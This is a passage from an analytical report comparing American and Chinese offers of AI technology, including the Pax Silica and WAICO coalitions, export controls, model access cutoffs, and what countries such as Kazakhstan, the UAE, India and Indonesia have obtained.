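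| Pax Silica fund, if Washington spent all of it in one year | $250 million | About $32 trillion | 0.0008% |

As a share of US output, Marshall Plan aid in an average year was about 1,400 times as large as the entire fund. To match it today, Washington would have to give away about $350 billion a year. Split equally among the 24 other signatories in ITIF's count, the fund would give each about $10 million, less than the estimated $16 million in extra American aid that a temporary seat on the UN Security Council brought a country.

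Washington hopes that private investors and sovereign wealth funds will add much more. Bean names SoftBank of Japan, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of Abu Dhabi as candidates. All three are from member countries, so the partners would supply a good part of the capital themselves. In the summer of 2026, Bean could point to few tangible results besides the Panama project and a training scheme with Stanford University, and he called for firm investments by the coalition's first anniversary in December. Members of the Senate committee that controls spending have asked the State Department for a strategy covering Pax Silica.

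The budget understates the offer, however, because a licence can be worth far more than a grant. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, models the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries and estimates that opening a year late would cost an American one about $550 million, or 5.5 per cent of its lifetime value. If the loss is similar elsewhere, a licence that lets one such data centre open a year sooner is worth more than twice the Pax Silica fund and costs the American taxpayer almost nothing. But so far nobody has shown that Pax Silica members get licences faster than other countries do.

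### The letter about choosing sides

American officials were at first relaxed about their partners' dealings with China. At a Washington think tank in January 2026, Helberg rejected the idea of a "purity test" and said that anyone who applied one "would quickly run out of friends", according to Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026). By August his department had drafted a letter that came close to such a test, addressed to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement.

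The State Department draft seen by Reuters urges governments to "choose deliberately", according to the agency's report in The Jerusalem Post. It says that membership of Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". An American official told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways", although the draft does not name China.

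The draft had no date, and Reuters could not learn when the department would send it or whether officials would change it first. By early December, no report had confirmed that the department had sent it. But the department took the same position publicly in its statement to the Associated Press about trusted partners. Kazakhstan was the obvious target, as the only country then known to have joined both coalitions. An analyst told RFE/RL (2026) in September that American pressure could easily backfire there, and on 9 November *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Kemelova, 2026) still described the country as a partner of both sides.

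The letter threatens governments with exclusion from Pax Silica. The obvious weakness of this threat is that they can lose only what Pax Silica gives them. According to Reuters, members get access to shared investment opportunities, while those who signed only the AI Opportunity Statement have agreed to little more than a "shared vision". Suppose a government values Pax Silica at 3 and WAICO at 2. If it has to choose, it will stay with the Americans, but it loses 2 and has reason to ask for compensation. If it values Pax Silica at only 1, it will leave Pax Silica. Washington could make a much stronger threat by tying chip licences to the choice, but the passages Reuters quoted contain no such threat.

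The State Department's plans for the cargo system also fit badly with the letter. Bean reports that the second phase would include Indonesia, which has not joined Pax Silica and is a founding member of WAICO. There is a practical reason to include it, since a system for tracking chips and minerals is less useful if it leaves out a major trading country. But Indonesia would then get a benefit of American partnership after making the choice the letter warns against.

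### Allies without the newest models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department made the American company Anthropic cut off all foreigners, even those living in the United States, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied equally to Japan, Britain and China. According to The National, Anthropic said the department was worried about hostile actors compromising the models and getting hold of them. OpenAI also had to release GPT-5.6 in stages because of government concerns.

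Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reported that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, so the cutoff lasted less than a month. Fable returned to general use, and Anthropic resumed Project Glasswing, a programme meant to give 150 more organisations in over 15 countries access to Mythos. The department kept the power to withdraw access again.

The cutoff confirms that a donor can withdraw remote access to a model almost immediately, even from allies, and that an American company has to comply. It is weaker evidence that Washington will use this power to extract concessions. The department gave a security reason and made no public demand, and an order that applies equally to all foreigners can't reward friends. That equal treatment was what made the order worrying for allies, because years of good relations had not earned them an exemption.

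The allies responded differently. The European Union signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June, while the ban was still in force. The European Commission presented the signing as a contribution to Europe's technological sovereignty, and had recently adopted measures to strengthen that sovereignty, including a new law on chips. After the ban ended, a Commission spokesman said that the EU wanted to intensify talks about access to Mythos but that its legislation was "not up for negotiation". Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, asked that trusted partners help design such controls, so that the rules would not be "something that gets imposed".

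A. J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments would join Pax Silica and use American technology where they could, then "build around what we can't". Cohere sells AI to governments that want alternatives to the largest American suppliers, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But former American officials have similar worries. Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, predicted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* that much of the world would "at least on the margin" come to prefer Chinese open-weight models. Daniel Remler, a former State Department technology adviser, said the AI industry was "frozen in place" while it waited for a more coherent policy.

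### Partners or customers

The administration sees no contradiction between promoting American AI and sometimes withholding it. A State Department representative told The National that technological dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive" and that Pax Silica is based on this understanding. Helberg said officials had managed the release of the most advanced models carefully so that friends and partners would not "get attacked or compromised in unintended ways". This is a serious argument when models can find and exploit flaws in software, because a thief who steals such a model from one careless partner exposes every other partner too.

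Helberg also thinks partners waste money when they try to build everything themselves. He called the push for digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive" and described its result as "synchronized mediocrity". Figures in Phillips-Robins and colleagues' paper partly support him. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than one complex that Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana. A country that insists on building its own frontier model would probably spend a great deal and still end up behind. On this view, a Dutch machine maker, a Kazakh mine and an American model developer all gain by specialising.

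Khrushchev used a similar argument on Romania's leaders, who did not trust it. Researchers at Chatham House, a British think tank, have criticised Washington for treating other countries more as customers than as partners. The June cutoff fits that criticism, since none of the governments that lost access had any formal say in the decision. But the UAE probably has more influence in Washington as a customer than a seat on a working group would give it, because it is buying chips on a scale that Nvidia and its shareholders would hate to lose.

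Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a different arrangement, in which democracies would build AI infrastructure together. Members would speed up approvals for each other's data centres and invest jointly in parts of the supply chain where they now depend on outsiders, such as critical minerals. They would also research the safety of frontier models together and report incidents using common standards. Phillips-Robins and colleagues see delay as the main obstacle. They estimate that a large data centre takes about 24 months to go from approval to running chips in the United States, compared with 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Governments could shorten those times without large subsidies.

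A coalition of this kind would fit Ohtsuki's finding that democratic leaders make better partners for costly joint efforts. Allies would also own part of the infrastructure, so they would have more to lose than access to American products. But the coalition would exclude the UAE, which has money to invest and comes first in the paper's ranking of places to build, at about 22 months. The ranking leaves out the recent war with Iran, and in the paper's scenario for a long conflict the UAE drops to sixth. Even so, an administration that mainly wants data centres built quickly by friendly governments has little reason to limit itself to democracies.

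### What the offers have bought so far

Most Pax Silica signatures are weak evidence of the effect of American transfers, because governments that already leaned towards Washington were the most likely to sign. Asia Society's *ASEAN Hedges with Pax Silica* describes Southeast Asian membership as more a bet on visible alignment with the United States than a way to obtain benefits. In the Philippines, one of two members from the region, 76.8 per cent of respondents to a 2026 survey would pick the United States over China if forced to choose. Luongo's model suggests that such governments may still ask for something in return for their support, but that support is not a measure of what the transfers achieved.

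The EU's signature is even harder to attribute to a transfer, because the EU signed just after the United States had taken something away from it. The EU may have shared the aim of secure supply chains, or it may have feared losing more if it stayed out. Switzerland had the same fear when it restricted its exports to the Soviet bloc, though it had taken no Marshall money. Under either explanation, the $250 million fund seems almost irrelevant to the EU's decision.

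The Philippine government has gone beyond signing Pax Silica by agreeing to develop an industrial hub under it at New Clark City, about two hours from Manila, on a site the size of 3,000 football fields. Maxwell reports government estimates that the hub could use up to 90 million litres of water a day. More than 70 organisations have formed a network against the project, and tens of thousands of people have protested. They fear water and electricity shortages and the displacement of hundreds of indigenous Ayta people. Offering benefits in return for one government's decision is therefore risky, because a later government could win votes by cancelling the deal.

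Compared with these cases, G42's break with Chinese suppliers is a real change of conduct, plausibly linked to American technology, but it involved only one company and began two years before Pax Silica existed. No member country is yet known to have removed Chinese equipment from its national networks, or stayed out of WAICO, in return for an American transfer. The attempt to make Kazakhstan choose had produced no visible result by November. Washington has obtained declarations and a promising set of working groups for very little public money. It has hardly tried spending more, so it is unknown whether doing so would achieve more.

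## What China offers in AI, and on what terms

The best-known part of China's AI offer is its open models, which require no deal with the Chinese government. A ministry in Nairobi can download Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot's Kimi and run it on its own servers without contacting anyone in China. Chinese companies also sell cloud services, network equipment and online access to their models, while the government has promised training and founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Because anyone can download the open models, it is not obvious what China gets in return for them.

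### Models that anyone can download

ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reports more than three billion downloads of Qwen models in six months, citing figures from Hugging Face, the American site where most developers get open models. Google's Gemma had 418 million across 2026 and Meta's Llama 227 million. Developers have also built more than 300,000 adapted versions of Qwen. But downloads are a poor measure of use, because a company whose servers fetch a new copy at every restart can add thousands to the count, while a ministry that serves a million people from one download adds one.

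Those are worldwide totals, and figures for individual countries are scarce. In January 2026 Microsoft estimated the market share of the chatbot made by DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, at 56 per cent in Belarus, 49 per cent in Cuba and 43 per cent in Russia. All three countries later joined WAICO, but the free chatbot probably had little influence on their decisions. They were on bad terms with Washington long before DeepSeek existed, and OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in any of them. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek, and its estimates cover the chatbot, not models that governments run themselves.

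The free models are now good enough for most uses. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A tax office using them to sort letters or answer routine questions would hardly notice either gap.

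Running a large Chinese model requires expensive hardware, even if the model itself is free. Kimi K3, released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. At one byte per parameter, it needs 2.8 terabytes of memory, the total on 35 Nvidia H100 chips. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $1 million, before electricity and engineers. Smaller versions of Qwen run on far cheaper machines but are less capable. A poor country given a free model may still have to pay most of the cost of using it.

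### Equipment and training

China has much less to offer in chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, mostly for customers in China. The preliminary American deal with the United Arab Emirates alone covered 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. Kessler had a reason to play down Huawei's output, and it has probably grown since, but Chinese developers want those chips too. Many foreign users therefore run Chinese models on American chips, which can give the United States some control over the AI that China shares.

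China's position in telecommunications is stronger. In *How the US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap*, Cronin and Lai describe Huawei as dominant in the 5G networks of Indonesia and much of the developing world. A phone company may keep such equipment for a decade and will need spare parts and software updates throughout. Huawei can also sell the company cloud and AI services that add to a system the company's engineers already know.

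President Xi Jinping made the official part of China's offer in Shanghai in July 2026. According to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), he promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over the next five years. He also promised AI application centres with six groups of countries, including the African Union and the Southeast Asian group ASEAN, and said China would help deploy its "Mazu" weather-warning system in 30 countries.

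The training programme is small. If China divided 1,000 places a year equally among about 130 developing countries, each would get seven or eight. In *US AI take-sides push risks tech split*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Qi and Yin (2026) describe these as places in training and seminar programmes, so some courses may last only days. The Mazu warning system might do more for China's reputation, provided people know which country supplied it. A family that leaves home before a flood can see the value of the warning, much as people could see the value of American HIV treatment.

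### What WAICO has done so far

China proposed WAICO in July 2025, but no government publicly joined for a year, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). The 29 countries that signed the founding agreement in July 2026 included ten in Africa and twelve in Asia, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Nine more had signed by mid-August. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam among those that signed on 31 July.

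China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO as an independent organisation that follows the UN Charter and the principle of "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits". The RCC, an association of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, ensuring that AI systems can work together and supporting open-source AI (*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established*, 2026).

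China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, nearly four months after the signing. No other member had yet done so. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China would work to get the organisation running, with a focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries, the state news agency Xinhua reported (Cao and Sun, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*).

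WAICO has a secretariat in Shanghai, but the ministry's summary of the agreement lists no other organs, budget, voting rules or duties for members. Official announcements up to November name no project that WAICO has completed. China itself promised the training places and the weather system, and could deliver both without WAICO. Pax Silica at least has a $250 million fund on paper and an invitation for bids in Panama.

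### What China could threaten to withhold

Suppose Kenya's tax office runs Moonshot's Kimi model on its own servers and Kenya's government then angers Beijing. Chinese officials cannot switch the model off. They could stop Moonshot from publishing the next version, but that would punish every other user too. If Moonshot did publish it, Kenya could download it like everyone else. A threat to withhold open weights from a single country is therefore very hard to believe.

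Even losing all access to new Chinese models would do limited damage for now, because users could switch to competing open models. On Raschka's figures, a government that switched to an American open-weight model would get one about three months less advanced. It would have to test the new model and repeat any extra training, for instance on Swahili tax forms, but it could reuse the same data. The loss could be greater if American companies also stopped publishing weights, or if their models stayed much more expensive to run.

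China has more control over users who reach a model through a Chinese company's website or cloud. The company can block a single country in minutes. But if the weights are public, another company can run the same model. Amazon and Microsoft began offering DeepSeek's R1 to their own cloud customers in early 2025. DeepSeek also designed its service to accept the same commands as OpenAI's, so a programmer can move simple software between them by changing a few lines. A Chinese host therefore has real leverage only over customers who use a closed Chinese model or who have built so much else on its cloud that they can't easily leave.

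Physical equipment gives China a better means of pressure, because a country cannot replace 10,000 phone masts with a download. If Huawei stopped supplying parts and security updates, a network that uses its equipment would keep working for a while, then become less reliable and easier to attack. Operators that also use Huawei's models to manage these networks could become more dependent on the company. But this leverage comes mainly from equipment that many countries bought before 2023, when few governments were thinking about language models, so it would exist without WAICO or Qwen.

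Technical standards could tie countries to China without any threat from Beijing. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, an article on the national security site War on the Rocks, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue that cheap Chinese models may entrench Chinese standards abroad, which would help Chinese exporters and raise costs for American ones. One Chinese government think tank tests models for "content safety", including how they answer questions about territorial sovereignty. If a WAICO member required a similar test for every AI system its ministries bought, an American company might have to choose between changing its model's answers on Taiwan and losing the contract. Wong and Fedasiuk wrote two months before governments signed the WAICO agreement, and no member is yet known to have adopted such a rule because of it.

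Chinese models might also influence users through their answers. Many either avoid subjects that Beijing considers sensitive or follow the official line on them, and a school that uses one could unintentionally pass this bias on to its pupils. But a user with the weights can retrain the model. Perplexity, an American company, released a version of R1 in February 2025 that it had trained to answer questions on these subjects. Most schools won't retrain a model, so their pupils would still get the default answers.

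China may also gain influence through training. An engineer who learned on Qwen and Huawei's cloud in Shanghai may well recommend them at home because she knows them. That may influence a ministry's next purchase, but it gives Beijing no obvious way to influence the country's vote on Taiwan. Nobody knows whether the Marshall Plan's training trips made Italian managers more loyal to the United States.

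### Export controls on Chinese models

Beijing has begun to consider restricting overseas access to China's best AI models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report published in July, describes meetings at which the Ministry of Commerce discussed restrictions with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Officials considered limits on both closed and open models, though these might apply only to future ones. Two people familiar with the talks said officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos to exploit weaknesses in Chinese software.

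The meetings followed other measures to keep AI technology in China. In April the state planning agency had ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China. At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts suggested sorting open models into tiers. Developers of basic tools would only have to file a form, more advanced models would need a security review, and the most sensitive would stay private or inside China.

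On 16 October China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers models that contain restricted technology when they are deployed abroad, but not access through programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A foreign company could send questions to a restricted model in China, but its Chinese supplier would face controls on putting a copy on servers abroad. Advance registration for some transfers took effect the same day, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

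The registration rule has not stopped open releases. Less than a week later, an account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to publish models openly and license them abroad (ChinaTechNews, *China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). It also said that AI companies could continue business "as usual" (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026). So China now has a procedure it could use to refuse a release, and two prominent companies have passed it.

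If Beijing used that procedure strictly, it would gain leverage over foreign users and lose some of its appeal to them. The draft restricts downloads, which China cannot take back, but not online access, which it can cut off at any time. A ministry that could no longer download the newest Kimi model might use it through Moonshot's website instead, and a Chinese official could then block that ministry without affecting anyone else. The purpose may simply be to keep technology away from American competitors, but the ministry would be just as easy to cut off.

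China could also offer the weights of its best models only to friendly governments, which would make WAICO membership worth more. This would be difficult to enforce because one careless official among 38 governments could put the weights online for everyone, whereas stealing chips requires moving hardware. China could much more easily reserve online access to the models for members.

Either policy would weaken China's main selling point. After the American cutoff of June 2026, a government could reasonably prefer a Chinese model on its own servers because no foreign official could turn it off. If that government couldn't count on getting the next version, it would be choosing between two unreliable suppliers. The Straits Times also notes that limits would probably raise costs for the many businesses that rely on cheap Chinese models. Some would pay more for American models, and others would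 keep using an old version for longer than they should.

### Sovereignty or a "tech trap"

China presents its offer as a defence of other countries' independence. In Shanghai, Xi compared AI development to a symphony and argued that no single country should monopolise it. A Chinese position paper submitted to the UN in July promised to respect each country's "digital sovereignty", meaning its right to choose its own path in digital technology. Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies told Qi and Yin that Washington wanted to draw a "digital curtain" across the world market. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi launched in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

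The open models are good evidence for this account. Unlike a government that uses a closed American service, one that runs Qwen on its own machines controls its data and can change the model. But opposing monopoly also suits China while it is in second place, and its commitment will be harder to keep if its models take the lead. The October draft suggests that security may come first. China also treats sovereignty as belonging to governments, which gives a ministry the right to censor a chatbot as well as to choose one.

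Patrick Cronin and his co-author Lai at the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, call the same offer a "tech trap". They argue that countries will come to depend on Chinese clouds, models, payment systems and training all at once, giving Beijing lasting political leverage. The mechanism is plausible, and it applies equally to the complete packages that Washington promotes. Their main examples are Indonesia, which quickly endorsed WAICO after years of Chinese investment, and the Chinese-controlled port of Chancay in Peru, where Chinese state companies supplied the management systems and automated vehicles. Both examples show a large Chinese presence, but Cronin and Lai do not identify a concession that Beijing obtained in either country by threatening to withdraw technology.

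They call this the successor to China's "debt trap", but the debt trap is a weak precedent. The standard example is Sri Lanka's port at Hambantota, which a Chinese company leased in 2017. Deborah Brautigam and Meg Rithmire argued in 2021 that Sri Lanka leased out the port to raise foreign currency, at a time when it owed most of its debt to other lenders, and that China did not seize it over unpaid Chinese loans.

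China's use of trade is better evidence for the critics. It blocked a range of Australian exports in 2020, after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, and Lithuanian exports in 2021, after Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under its own name. So Beijing will exploit other countries' dependence on it during a dispute. But Australia kept its main policies and the Taiwanese office stayed open, partly because exporters found other buyers. AI customers who run open models could similarly switch to alternatives, but a country with a Chinese phone network and a Chinese cloud would find it much harder.

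Cronin and Lai nevertheless want Washington to respond with complete packages of its own, which they say would help countries avoid dependence. Wong and Fedasiuk make the more modest claim that Beijing can gain diplomatically even though its diplomacy on AI may have been more performance than substance. WAICO's first months fit that claim, since China has gained a headquarters, 38 signatures and the UN secretary-general's approval without having to announce a budget.

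### Whether WAICO is a bloc

WAICO is not yet a bloc, because its members have not agreed to limit their dealings with the United States. No published term of the agreement requires a member to buy Chinese equipment, vote with China or reject an American offer. The main risk of joining so far is that Washington may shut WAICO members out of its own coalition.

Membership also brings few exclusive benefits. Non-members can download Qwen, and China has promised its training places to developing countries in general. WAICO members can take part in discussions about standards, and may have a better chance of Chinese attention later. Joining requires so little of governments that the number of members is weak evidence of China's influence over them.

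This could change if WAICO adopted binding standards that American products could not meet, or if China reserved its best models for members. China insists on exclusivity when it cares enough, as with diplomatic recognition of Taiwan. But it has little reason to demand exclusivity in AI while its organisation is new and has little to offer. A government that had to choose might well keep its access to American chips and leave WAICO. Letting governments belong to both blocs adds to WAICO's membership and requires China to give up almost nothing.

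## What countries between the two have obtained

Kazakhstan joined both coalitions within three weeks in the summer of 2026, and by late November it had faced no visible penalty for doing so. Its government has announced a site for 100,000 American AI chips, but most of that site is still earthworks and foundations. India, the United Arab Emirates and Indonesia have also been promised more than they have received, and it is often hard to tell whether the rivalry between the superpowers led to either the promises or the deliveries.

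### Kazakhstan

Oil makes up about half of Kazakhstan's exports, and the government hopes AI will become another, though almost none of the technology is Kazakh. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes AI as a political priority for President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev. He chairs a council on AI, put a deputy prime minister in charge of a new AI ministry, and devoted his 2025 annual address to the subject.

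American companies supply Kazakhstan with the parts that are hardest to replace. Both of the country's national supercomputers run on Nvidia's H200 chips, and the first started late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence. The two main Kazakh-language models, KazLLM and Sherkala, build on weights that Meta published. Google Cloud has agreed to run a node in Astana.

The biggest project is Data Center Valley at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining city with large power stations. In June 2026, shortly before Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the AI ministry and the phone company Kazakhtelecom signed framework agreements there with Firebird, an American data-centre developer that works with Nvidia. Euronews' *Data Centre Valley* (2026) put the agreements at €8.6 billion (about $10 billion). The AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, says the site will run 100,000 chips.

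Construction is at an early stage. *Firebird AI построит в Казахстане ИИ ЦОД мощностью 480 МВт* (2026), an article on the Russian trade site ServerNews, reports that by November builders had begun laying foundations for one of the first three data centres, at 68 megawatts, and had finished 70 per cent of the earthworks for Firebird's, at 164 megawatts. The third would add 72. The government wants all 304 megawatts running by the end of 2027, but according to RUSI, Madiyev was planning in October on only 186 by then. Preliminary agreements with Firebird and two other companies cover another 480 megawatts.

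The buildings will also need licensed chips. AiSeek's *Firebird.ai Secures Nvidia Licence for 45,000 GPUs in Kazakhstan* (2026) reports that Firebird has permission to export 45,000 recent Nvidia chips to the site. The report is a machine-written news summary, so the figure needs better confirmation. At roughly 2 kilowatts a chip, 45,000 would use about 90 megawatts, a little over half the capacity of Firebird's building. If the report is right, Kazakhstan has not lost access to these chips by joining WAICO.

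China's contribution is more scattered. Kazakh phone companies use Huawei equipment. Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) lists several joint projects, including AI models for managing water and a course in China where Kazakh space engineers learned to spot natural disasters in satellite data. In August, four days after Reuters revealed the American draft letter about choosing sides, the Chinese and Kazakh academies of sciences signed an agreement to develop an AI platform for research. ServerNews reports that China Energy, a Chinese state company, is also discussing a data centre in the valley. American officials may not like having it so close to thousands of licensed Nvidia chips.

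Kazakhstan sells materials to both superpowers. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) says the country mined about 40 per cent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 per cent of what American reactor operators received, second only to Canada. One Kazakh plant makes nuclear-fuel pellets, beryllium and tantalum. A mining company plans to produce 15 tonnes a year of gallium, a metal that is used in some chips and comes nearly all from China. But if Kazakhstan held back uranium to get better terms on chips, it would lose revenue and buyers would look for other mines. Its exports help mainly by giving Washington a reason to stay on good terms with Kazakhstan.

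American demands on the region have changed repeatedly. In November 2025, *US Central Asia summit raw materials and declarations* (2025), by the Polish think tank OSW, noted that the Trump administration had stopped asking Central Asian governments to limit their cooperation with Russia and China. The draft letter of August 2026 took the opposite approach. Then, on 19 October, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told journalists in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, that the United States would not tell Central Asian countries whom to deal with, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti. *NVIDIA CEO Proposes Kazakhstan as Global Hub for Physical AI* (Kemelova, 2026) reported that four days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, proposed Kazakhstan as a world centre for "physical AI", meaning AI that controls robots and other machines.

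This sequence is only modest evidence of leverage. The Firebird agreements came a month before WAICO existed, so Kazakhstan cannot have won them by joining it. A more plausible concession is that Rubio appeared in October to drop the demand that countries choose a side, which American officials had floated in August. But no report has confirmed that Washington formally put that demand to Kazakhstan, so there may have been nothing to drop. Rubio was also in the region to promote American deals, and would have had reason to reassure his hosts whatever Kazakhstan had signed.

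If Washington did insist, Kazakhstan might not agree. An analyst quoted by RFE/RL would not predict what its government would do, but doubted that it would choose the United States over China on certain issues and thought it might hold talks with Washington to explain why it did not want to choose. Kazakhstan's trade with the United States was $4.2 billion in 2024, according to OSW. Its trade with China, with which it shares a long border, was roughly seven to ten times as large, depending on whose customs figures one uses. But China cannot replace 100,000 Nvidia chips. Kazakhstan can resist the draft letter largely because the United States has not tied chip licences to the letter.

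Russia may cause Kazakhstan more trouble than WAICO does. In late November Tokayev declared his support for the Russian companies Sberbank and Yandex in the Kazakh market, according to the Ukrainian agency UNN. Sberbank is under American sanctions. If American officials suspected that Sberbank was renting computing power at Ekibastuz, they would have a stronger reason to refuse the next licence than Kazakhstan's seat in WAICO gives them.

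Armenia received American chips as part of a more specific bargain. Constantin (2026), in *The US paid for a peace deal in Nvidia chips*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that American negotiators used expanded chip approvals as an inducement in Armenia's peace deal with Azerbaijan. This is close to the trade that the aid-for-policy models describe, though both governments had other reasons to make peace. ServerNews' *Firebird готовится превратить Армению в американский ИИ-хаб* (2026) reports that Firebird opened a 15-megawatt data centre in Armenia in August and plans to reach 300 megawatts by the end of 2027. Firebird has reserved a fifth of the computing power, currently 3 megawatts, for local users. The rest will go to foreign companies, so a country may get to use only a small share of the chips it hosts.

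### India, the Emirates and Indonesia

India joined Pax Silica in February 2026 and has stayed out of WAICO. Its main asset is its market. In late 2025 Google promised to invest $15 billion over five years in an AI hub on the east coast, and Microsoft promised $17.5 billion for cloud and AI. The data centres will take years to build, but Indians received other benefits almost immediately. OpenAI gave them a free year of a basic paid ChatGPT plan, and Google gave customers of Jio, the country's largest phone company, 18 free months of its paid AI service.

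American companies were competing with each other for India's users, so India did not need a Chinese offer to get these deals. It had banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020 after a deadly border clash, so a threat to rebuild its networks with Huawei equipment would not have been very believable. India does use the Chinese alternative where doing so has little downside. In January 2025, its technology minister said India would host DeepSeek's open models on Indian servers. The government also pays for some AI itself, renting about 38,000 chips to researchers and start-ups for less than a dollar an hour each.

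India may have joined Pax Silica more for tariff relief than for AI. In August 2025 the United States raised its tariffs on many Indian goods to 50 per cent, half of it to punish India for buying Russian oil. A trade deal announced less than three weeks before India joined cut the rate to 18 per cent. The tariff relief resembles Johnson's monthly wheat shipments more than the competition over steel plants, because only the United States could lift American tariffs and a rival offer like the Soviet Union's would not have been a substitute.

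The United Arab Emirates, which has cheap energy and more capital than it can invest at home, has obtained the most computing power of these countries. The preliminary deal would give G42, the Emirati AI company, about 100,000 chips a year. The licence G42 received in November 2025 covered up to 35,000, about a third of that. Microsoft also disclosed that month that it held new licences to ship chips to the Emirates with the combined power of 60,400 Nvidia A100s, an older model. The country has gained a lot, but the 100,000 figure is a poor guide to how many chips have arrived.

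The Emirates gave up some Chinese hardware for this but kept using Chinese models. K2 Think, a reasoning model that G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released in September 2025, builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Washington did not visibly object. A government that wants to hedge may therefore do best to align with the superpower that controls a scarce resource on that resource alone, and remain free to choose its suppliers for whatever is plentiful.

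Indonesia is a founding member of WAICO and does not belong to Pax Silica, but American companies have supplied much of its advanced AI. Microsoft opened a group of data centres there in May 2025 as part of a $1.7 billion investment. The Indonesian phone company Indosat and the technology company GoTo built their Indonesian-language models on open weights from Meta and Google. China has promised an AI application centre for Southeast Asia, and Huawei equipment already runs in Indonesia's networks. Indonesia mines more than half of the world's nickel, though Chinese companies control most of the smelting.

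Indonesia also earns money by doing business with both sides. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal traced about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to a data centre in Jakarta. Indosat had bought them for around $100 million after finding a Shanghai AI company to rent them. American rules did not forbid this. Indonesia gained from the rivalry because the Shanghai company could not have bought the chips in China. The gain may not last, because each such deal strengthens the case in Washington for stricter licences.

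| Country | Promised | Received, by the latest reports |
|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | 100,000 chips at a $10 billion site | Two supercomputers, a site under construction and a reported licence for 45,000 chips |
| Armenia | 300 megawatts by the end of 2027 | 15 megawatts, a fifth of it for local users |
| India | Tens of billions of dollars in American data centres | Free subscriptions for many users; about 38,000 chips in a scheme that its own government pays for |
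| UAE | Up to 500,000 chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 | A licence for up to 35,000 for G42, and separate licences for Microsoft |
| Indonesia | A Chinese-backed regional AI centre; $1.7 billion from Microsoft | Microsoft's data centres and about 2,300 Blackwell chips that Indosat bought |

### Advice for middle powers

Researchers at Chatham House sort middle powers' options into four strategies: specialise, align, share sovereignty or hedge. The Netherlands specialises in the machines that print chips, while the Philippines aligns with Washington. European Union members share sovereignty when they regulate AI together, and Kazakhstan hedges. Most governments combine several strategies. The Emirates align on chips and hedge on models, and Kazakhstan also hopes to specialise in cheap electricity. Examples like these don't show whether any government did better than it would have with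 another strategy.

Analysts at the Brookings Institution put more weight on keeping the ability to choose between suppliers. For a health ministry, this could mean owning its data and writing software that works with more than one company's models. The theory of switching costs supports this advice, since a ministry that can change suppliers cheaply has less to fear when its contract runs out. But if this flexibility adds 15 per cent to the price of every system, a poor ministry may reasonably decide to risk depending on one supplier. There is little evidence yet of governments paying for this flexibility and then using it to get better terms.

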